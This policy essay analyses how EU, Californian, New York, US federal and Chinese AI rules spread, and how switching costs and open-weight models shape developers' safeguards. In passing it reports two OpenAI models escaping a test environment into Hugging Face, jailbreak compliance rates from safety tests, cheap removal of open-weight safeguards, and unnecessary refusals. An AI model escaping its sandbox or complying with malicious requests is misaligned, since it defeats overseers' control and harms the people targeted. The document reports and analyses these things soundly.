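While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted which European rules would spread in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They started from Bradford's five conditions and looked most closely at whether a firm can cheaply split its conduct by region. That depends on how early in development the European version must diverge from the others. A notice on a chatbot's screen can be added late, and a developer can easily show it only to European visitors. A rule about training data requires what they call early forking, because a second version of the model needs a second round of training. The earlier the fork, the more likely a firm is to sell its European version everywhere.

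| Part of the EU's rules | 2022 forecast: would firms apply it worldwide? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | Duties postponed to August 2028 |
| AI that hires or manages workers | Plausible | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the Act covered them and compliance required early forking | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
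| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, though the effect would be weak | In force since August 2026 |
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | Mostly unlikely | Most bans in force since February 2025 |

Their most confident forecast, about medical devices and other regulated products, has not been tested because Europe has postponed the relevant requirements. They may also have overestimated the GDPR as a precedent. They called its effect on firms abroad robust, citing a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the rights to delete their data and to move it elsewhere. Frankenreiter checked more of the law's requirements and found that few American sites extended most of them to Americans.

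The row on general-purpose models matters most for frontier developers. The 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for these models, and Siegmann and Anderljung correctly anticipated that lawmakers might add some.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used in training. They have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

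A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that follows this chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will accept, assesses each model against it, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer therefore largely sets its own level of acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge it.

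Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so signing had a commercial benefit.

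Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest for "overreach". TechInformed noted that the early list of signatories included no Chinese companies. Meta and any Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe must still comply with the Act, but they have to show that they comply in another way.

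The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

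The EU has limited capacity to check what AI providers tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The GDPR had a similar weakness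 in its early years.

### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

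New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version also barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

| | EU, for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
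| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Regulator can enforce it from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe, but no more than $1 million per violation in California. California's SB 53 makes developers keep the promises in their current frameworks, but lets them weaken those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

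Siegmann and Anderljung thought a US state such as California was more likely to adopt European ideas than Congress was. California and New York have since passed laws that overlap with the EU's, but this is weak evidence that they copied the EU, because the leading developers had already published the kind of safety frameworks these laws require by May 2024. Lawmakers in the US and the EU seem to have borrowed from the companies at least as much as from each other.

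Anthropic backed California's SB 53 before it passed, and the law required little change from the company because it already published most of what the law required. This resembles Vogel's account of the German carmakers. The new AI laws have probably done more to hold laggards to existing practice than to raise the leaders' standards.

### Which duties can stop at a border

For AI, the cost of running two versions depends mainly on whether a duty changes the model itself or only how people use it.

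Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in profit outside Europe, and a European rule changes how it must train its model, making the model slightly less useful. Selling that model outside Europe would reduce the developer's profit there by 2%, or $100 million a year. Training and running a second model would cost $500 million a year, so the developer sells the European model everywhere. Suppose instead that the rule requires a filter that screens each request. Running the filter outside Europe would cost $60 million a year in computing and lost customers, while switching it off there would cost $1 million, so the developer uses it only in Europe.

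Medical devices are the clearest example of firms applying one region's testing requirements to products they sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung report that manufacturers tend to make one product that meets both European and American rules. Much of the cost of developing a device goes into studies that show it is safe and effective, and a second version could mean repeating them. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because testing a model costs far less than training it. But a developer that tests a model for Europe is testing the same model it sells in America, so what it learns about the model's dangers applies in both places.

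Firms can also change or withhold a product in one market. In 2019 Tesla used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe, where the rules had tightened, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no right to use the versions that could interpret images. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, including data protection law. A rule about training can therefore fail to spread even when a separate model for the regulated market would be too expensive, because the developer can leave that market out.

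Developers can also delay a model's European release rather than withhold it entirely. The AI Act's duties apply when a developer offers a model in Europe, so the developer can release it in the United States first and complete the European assessment later. European customers then wait, while developers still compete to release first everywhere else. The Act will therefore probably affect the speed of development less than it affects what developers know about their models.

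Filters against misuse are a difficult case because developers can easily switch them off by region, yet a filter that covers only users in Europe would not protect Europe from a criminal who uses the model elsewhere. The Commission could reasonably argue that reducing the risk to Europe requires a filter that covers everyone. That argument is much weaker for duties that mainly protect the user, such as the duty to tell people that a chatbot is not human.

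### Whether developers changed their practice worldwide

Peukert and colleagues measured the same website practices before and after a law took effect. Nobody appears to have done this for AI models, so the existing evidence is indirect.

Companies promised frontier safety policies in Seoul more than a year before the code was ready, so the code cannot be the main reason for them. Expecting the Act may still have encouraged some companies.

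Some of the code's signatories look no more careful than the companies that stayed out, so a signature alone is poor evidence of a company's practice. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, xAI got an F despite signing the safety chapter, and Mistral had no safety policy despite signing the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and its grade rose slightly. The comparison is rough, because much of what the code requires goes privately to the AI Office, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone when the institute published its grades.

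Marking AI-generated content is the practice most likely to change worldwide. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to put a machine-readable mark on the images, sound, video and text their systems produce. According to Gao, more than 180 organisations signed a separate code on marking. One of them, OpenAI, has extended its marking to audio. The marking combines content credentials, a record attached to the file, with SynthID, a watermark hidden in the content. A mark is most useful if it stays with a file across borders, and a developer saves little by leaving it out outside the EU.

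But other large markets were introducing similar requirements. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. California lawmakers had chosen August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU, as the start date for a law requiring hidden marks in images, video and audio. A developer subject to all three sets of rules would have good reason to use one system for everyone. The marking may therefore be a good example of trading up, but not a clear example of a Brussels effect.

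### Delays and a new ban in Europe

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that member states approved in June 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for standalone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover moved from August 2027 to August 2028. National governments were not ready to enforce the rules. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

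A delay lowers a legal standard until the delay ends and weakens companies' incentive to prepare. A company that invested early to meet the 2026 deadline has already paid for work that its slower rivals can put off. If firms expect further delays, fewer will comply before the next deadline.

The same law added one new ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban took effect in December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. Competition gives developers little reason to protect the people in such images. Lawmakers thus postponed broad duties that would have cost many European businesses money, and added a narrow one with few respectable opponents. They kept the duties on general-purpose models, the heaviest of which fall mostly on American companies.

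### Washington and the state laws

In the United States, the main threat to strict state AI laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of a single national rule still need Congress or the courts to act.

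Congress has since considered overriding state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

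A Senate draft in September went further on safety. It would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state laws. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets the government block a release, so the federal draft is stricter on this point than the laws it would replace.

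Anthropic circulated a draft of its own AI safety bill. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The companies' evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

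Anthropic's draft fits two explanations. The first is that a firm that already meets a strict standard gains when the law imposes it on rivals, as in Vogel's theory, and a national law would reach developers that ignore voluntary policies. The second is that a firm that helps write the law can choose terms that suit it. Unlicensed evaluators are a particular concern, since even New York's licensed garages were lenient with their customers.

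A federal override therefore does not always lower safety standards. The effect depends on whether the federal duties are stricter than the state laws they replace, and on what happens when those duties prove inadequate. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions, it exempted California, which left one state free to test stricter rules. A three-year freeze on all states would leave none free to do this, and AI can change a lot in that time.

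Congress has not passed a national AI standard. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely.

### China's plans

Siegmann and Anderljung expected Beijing to regulate private technology firms strictly but to have little direct influence on products abroad, because companies often make separate versions for China. China has so far relied on rules for particular uses, such as the one on labelling. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal,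 warned that an uncontrolled acceleration in AI could threaten human survival.

These are plans, and their effect abroad would depend on what the standards cover. A rule about which political topics a chatbot may discuss doesn't protect foreign customers, but a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release could, because Chinese developers export the same models they use at home. China could then raise safety standards in other countries as an exporter, whereas the EU does so as a buyer. A Chinese testing duty would also weaken the argument, common in Washington, that American rules only help a rival that has none.

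### Holding companies to their published promises

The United States does have one national law that can apply to safety promises. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the safeguard.

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), which would let it compare what the companies did with what they told the public. On the same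 day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency has not announced any finding that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law.

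Such an investigation could partly solve the problem of credence qualities, because the agency can demand internal documents and sworn testimony that customers never see. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If breaking promises becomes expensive, companies will find it harder to quietly abandon the safeguards they publish, and buyers will have more reason to trust them.

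The same power can discourage disclosure. A deception case needs a misleading statement or omission, so a developer that publishes detailed commitments gives the agency more to test than one that publishes vague principles. Lawyers may well advise developers to promise less. The FTC can limit this effect by also using its power over unfair practices, which does not depend on a promise. SB 53 also limits it by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

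Much also depends on whether the FTC treats companies alike. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's new task force on superintelligence. Anthropic, which had already clashed with the Defense Department, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If companies believe the agency chooses its targets for political reasons, they will learn to avoid offending the government rather than to keep their safety promises.

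## 2025 to 2026: Switching costs and open-weight models

Customers who notice a failure can punish the AI developer immediately by moving to a rival, whereas a government investigation can take years. Whether they move depends partly on the switching cost, which is the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier. A low switching cost doesn't always make developers more careful, because it also makes it easier for customers to leave over a safeguard.

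### How lock-in changes the return to a safeguard

A customer is locked in when leaving would cost more than staying with a worse supplier. Farrell and Klemperer's economics survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, explains that lock-in gives a supplier power over its existing customers, so suppliers compete hard to win new ones. Suppose serving a customer costs any supplier $100 a year, and changing supplier costs the customer $30. In the second year, the current supplier can charge up to $130. Competition for that extra profit pushes the first year's price down to about $70, so the customer pays $200 over two years, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer think lock-in usually turns out worse than this, with weaker competition and a larger advantage for established firms.

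A supplier can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality decline. A first-year discount may compensate the customers, but not the third parties whom a neglected safeguard would have protected.

Lock-in can raise or lower a safeguard's private return. In the earlier formula, it shrinks both G, the margin gained from buyers who value the safeguard, and F, the margin lost from buyers it inconveniences, because both depend on customers being able to switch. The table applies this to the earlier invented example of a fraud-detection system and shows the developer's yearly return in millions of dollars.

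| Case | Customers move freely | Half are locked in | All are locked in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point (G = 2, F = 5) | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| A trusted audit makes the system visible (G = 6, F = 5) | +2 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Starting point, but the developer pays for only 1% of the harm | −4.4 | −2.9 | −1.4 |

Lock-in makes developers less likely to drop a safeguard that annoys customers, but it also gives them less reason to keep one that customers want. If customers cannot leave, a developer weighs only the safeguard's cost against its expected liability. It keeps the safeguard if it expects to pay for a fair share of the harm and drops it if it expects to pay almost nothing. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the second effect. A business may monitor its AI supplier and find a problem, but it can do little if switching is expensive, so the supplier has less reason to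 fix it.

The prospect of lock-in also makes releasing first more valuable. If a developer earns $100 a year from each subscriber and keeps 30% of them each year, a new subscriber is worth about $143, ignoring interest. If it keeps 90%, that rises to $1,000. Winning a million subscribers before a rival is ready would then be worth $1 billion instead of $143 million, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to skip a month of testing. A firm that already leads may feel less of this pressure. Farrell and Klemperer describe how a supplier with many captive customers may prefer to keep its prices high and leave new customers to smaller rivals.

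### How readily people and businesses leave

American consumers often drop their AI subscriptions. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a National Bureau of Economic Research study that used card payments by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. OpenAI kept 77% of its new paying customers after one month and about 45% after a year. Anthropic kept about 65% after a month and 30% after a year, and Google kept just over 20% after a year. Retention among established customers was higher, at roughly 70 to 90%, but still below the roughly 95% at Netflix and Spotify.

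Some people who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether, but new models seem to draw customers from rivals. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, about 25% more of the other company's exclusive customers than usual began paying for it. If 2% would normally have done so that month, 2.5% did. A 10% price increase cut demand by 46%. At that rate, a developer that raised its price by 1% to pay for safety work would lose around 5% of its sales, unless customers valued the work.

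Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026. During those months, the company released Claude 4.6, in February, and had a public dispute with the Defense Department. Some new customers may have been rewarding its restraint, but card payments don't show which customers did so and which simply wanted the better model.

Some customers pay several suppliers at once, which economists call multihoming. They can leave one supplier more easily because they already use a replacement. According to YipitData, which analyses email receipts, 72.5% of ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude still subscribed to ChatGPT six months later, compared with 80.4% of other subscribers. Claude may not have caused the difference, since people who try several products may be less loyal to all of them.

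Businesses that build software on AI models usually pay by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied these customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single connection. Customers there can easily switch models, and new models became popular within weeks. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it mainly drew users from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of rivals' models did not obviously decline. Many customers also kept paying $3 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test.

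*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only about 30% of its traffic that September, and that none of them had existed in February. It also found that, among firms using models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. These figures overstate how many firms had a second supplier, because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time. Most of the firms using several models also sent more than 90% of their work to one of them.

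Customers have continued to replace models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the half-life of a model in use was six weeks, based on data from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Replacing a model is harder when customers or employees already depend on the product built around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working application. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless.

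These figures suggest that a developer with an unreliable or outdated model can lose customers within months, which should help keep reliability high. They are much weaker evidence about safeguards, because the studies record what customers paid for or used, not why they left. Fradkin suggests that customers may have stayed with Claude for qualities that benchmarks miss, for its brand, or because it worked well with their coding tools. Customers' quick response to new releases is much better documented than their reasons for staying or leaving, and it gives developers a strong reason to hurry.

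### What agents and stored memory do to the cost of leaving

Much of the cost of changing software suppliers is the labour of moving data, rewriting connections to other programs and testing the result. AI agents can increasingly do this work, so *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that lock-in based on it will disappear. Lock-in would remain only where a supplier holds information that a customer can't export, such as a long history of interactions, or where the other people on a network refuse to move.

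*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how today's products make changing suppliers both easier and harder. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets a customer keep the same connections when it changes models. But an agent also builds up memory and saved working state on its supplier's computers, so the customer loses more by leaving as these accumulate.

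For someone who uses a chatbot as a confidant, the loss from switching may be emotional as well as practical. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that they would have to start again with a system that knows nothing about them. This could make a harmful product harder to leave. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged for a year may be especially unwilling to switch, despite having a strong need to. A legal right to move one's history to another supplier would reduce this lock-in, provided the new supplier could read it.

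People can already download some of their data and give it to an AI system of their choice. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that the effort and computing cost may deter most people, and that they usually still have to send the data to a large AI company. According to the paper, this should change as more models run on people's own devices.

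Easier switching also creates a safety risk. A business that has tested one model for dangerous mistakes knows little about how a replacement will behave. If agents cut the engineering work of switching from weeks to hours, the business may switch more often and test each new model less carefully. Regulators and insurers could reasonably ask for new tests after each switch, and agents could do some of the testing.

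### The share, price and quality of open-weight models

Switching costs matter more when the alternative is very cheap. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 to 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Even at this discount, open models did not win most customers in 2025. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to about 25% by December as customers took up a cheap closed coding model from xAI.

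According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Agents caused much of this growth. They reread their own work many times and by November sent 79% of all tokens, so small price differences added up quickly for their owners. Open-weight models had also become good enough at long tasks to compete for this work.

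Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. They processed 22 to 27% of the tokens in November, so they cost roughly eight to ten times as much per token as open models on average. OpenRouter's customers include many small software developers, so these shares overstate the use of open models elsewhere. Menlo Ventures' figures for open-model use by businesses are much lower.

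Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed in the week to November 22. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House committees on homeland security and China published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that the models are cheap, easy to customise and almost as good as the leading American ones, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

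Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could replace most of the others more easily.

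Two Western companies have recently released alternatives. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week on OpenRouter, compared with 78 trillion for DeepSeek's most popular model, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

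On those figures, a task that Ergo completes successfully costs about 13% as much as one that Claude Opus 5.5 does. That is a good bargain for a programmer who can check the results automatically. But Ergo fails on 35% of tasks, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a buyer who can't spot the failures accepts lower reliability to save money.

Open-weight models are close behind closed models in some dangerous skills. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in warning about Zhipu's model.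 However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

### How the safeguards compare

Tests of earlier models found large differences in safeguards. In September 2025, a NIST centre's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

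Open weights don't explain the whole difference. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (Kassianik and Karbasi, 2025) describes a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get six models to comply with 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 with 96%, but OpenAI's closed GPT-4o complied with 86%. Two other closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, complied with 36% and 26%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results still show that a closed model can have weak safeguards and that its developer has to choose to strengthen them.

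The more lasting difference is that after release, a closed developer can still monitor accounts, block a criminal and correct a weakness for everyone at once, while the developer of a downloadable model can't do this for copies that other people run. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of doing so for Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

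Most businesses rent open models from hosting companies rather than run downloaded copies themselves, and these hosts can add their own filters and monitoring. Demirer and colleagues found that by late 2025 at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open models, and that a host's use fell by about 11% when its price rose by 10%. On that estimate, a host that raised its price by 2% to pay for monitoring would lose about 2% of its traffic and keep nearly the same revenue. Price competition therefore seems to leave hosts some room for safeguards. However, a criminal can look for a host that doesn't monitor, much as drivers in New York could look for a lenient garage.

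### Whether permissive rivals changed closed developers' rules

The best-documented response to open-weight competition is OpenAI's decision to release open-weight language models again. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. It first tested how dangerous the model would be if someone deliberately removed its safeguards, and concluded that the danger was below its threshold for high risk. DeepSeek's success probably contributed to the change, but OpenAI still ran a safety test that competition with DeepSeek didn't require.

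In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In *Responsible AI*, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis (2025) explained the change partly by referring to a global competition for AI leadership, which they argued democracies should lead. But they were writing about rivalry between countries, and a buyer such as a defence ministry could have influenced the decision more than any open-weight model.

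Developers have also reduced refusals. Anthropic said in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that its new model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. In March 2025 OpenAI loosened the rules for its image generator, and Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said it was replacing broad refusals with a more precise approach to preventing harm. That October Altman promised to allow erotica for verified adults. He wrote that OpenAI's earlier restrictions, adopted out of caution about mental health, had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people.

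In *The Llama 4 Herd* (2025), Meta announced that its new models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7%, and described their performance in this area as comparable to that of Grok, a permissive rival from xAI. Meta was evidently using a rival's conduct as a benchmark. But Llama 4 was itself an open-weight model, and refusing to discuss politics prevents little serious harm.

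The OpenAI and Anthropic changes fit the theory that developers relax rules to keep customers, but they don't show that open-weight rivals were the reason. Customers complain about unnecessary refusals whether or not they have a permissive alternative. xAI had begun offering sexualised chatbot companions a few months before Altman's promise, so a closed rival is at least as plausible an influence on that decision. US political pressure against perceived AI bias and censorship could explain some of the other changes.

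A model may also refuse fewer requests because its filter has become more accurate. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The old filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and mistakenly blocks 2% of the harmless ones, for 20,930 refusals in all. The new filter still blocks 95% of the harmful requests but only 0.5% of the harmless ones, for 5,945 refusals, a drop of 72%. To show that a developer has lowered its standard, a researcher would have to find that the new model also complies with more harmful requests.

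Competition might then improve safeguards. An accurate filter may cost more than a crude one, but it drives away fewer customers, so developers have more reason to pay for it when customers can easily leave.

Open-weight rivals may affect closed developers' prices more than their safeguards. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which people who gain little from AI move to a cheap open alternative, while those who gain most stay with the premium product. The closed developer does best by cutting prices for customers in between. Lower margins could leave it with less money for safety work. But if the customers who most dislike refusals have left for open models, those who remain may object less to safeguards, and the developer has less reason to loosen them.

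Safeguards against the most serious misuse have so far not changed in the same way as everyday refusals. Anthropic has kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and the developer of Mythos Preview initially held it back from general release. No developer of closed models appears to have said that it weakened such a safeguard because of an open-weight rival. OpenAI's policy would require it to announce such a change, so there should be a public record if it ever uses its competitor clause.

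Zhipu's model makes it harder to decide whether to hold back a closed model, because doing so prevents less misuse once anyone can download a model with similar abilities. But the five-month gap could still have helped if software companies used it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tools. A developer that delays a release mainly to give others time to prepare should consider how far behind its open-weight rivals are and what defenders can do before those rivals catch up.

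### What open weights offer researchers and buyers

Open weights can also raise safety standards. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model's inner workings and test it without asking the developer's permission. They can also repeat a test on the same model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire the version they studied. Their findings could help buyers judge qualities, such as safety, that are hard to assess even after using a model.

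However, inspection has limits, because nobody can simply read a model's intentions or training data from its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Companies that publish weights also don't necessarily disclose much else. Meta and Mistral, both known for their open-weight models, had two of the largest score drops in the 2025 transparency index.

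Control of data is a clearer benefit. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to trust the developer's promise to delete its customers' records. It still has to protect those servers, but it can check their security itself. The House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Open weights also limit the power of the largest developers. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model usually doesn't change after launch, while hosts of open models often cut their prices. If one host raises its prices or handles data carelessly, a customer can take the same model to another. A developer can't withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, so the customer can refuse a new version that it considers less safe.

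The chairs of the House committees fear that free models will eventually create a different kind of dependence. They compare Chinese AI to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This resembles the pattern Farrell and Klemperer describe, in which a bargain is followed by a higher price. However, a company can keep running the copy it has, so the threat is mainly to future upgrades. Losing those upgrades would matter if most businesses replace their models as quickly as Vercel's customers do.

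*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the investigation politically motivated and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides have an obvious national interest, but DoorDash's estimates suggest that lock-in is weak for most products, though real for some.

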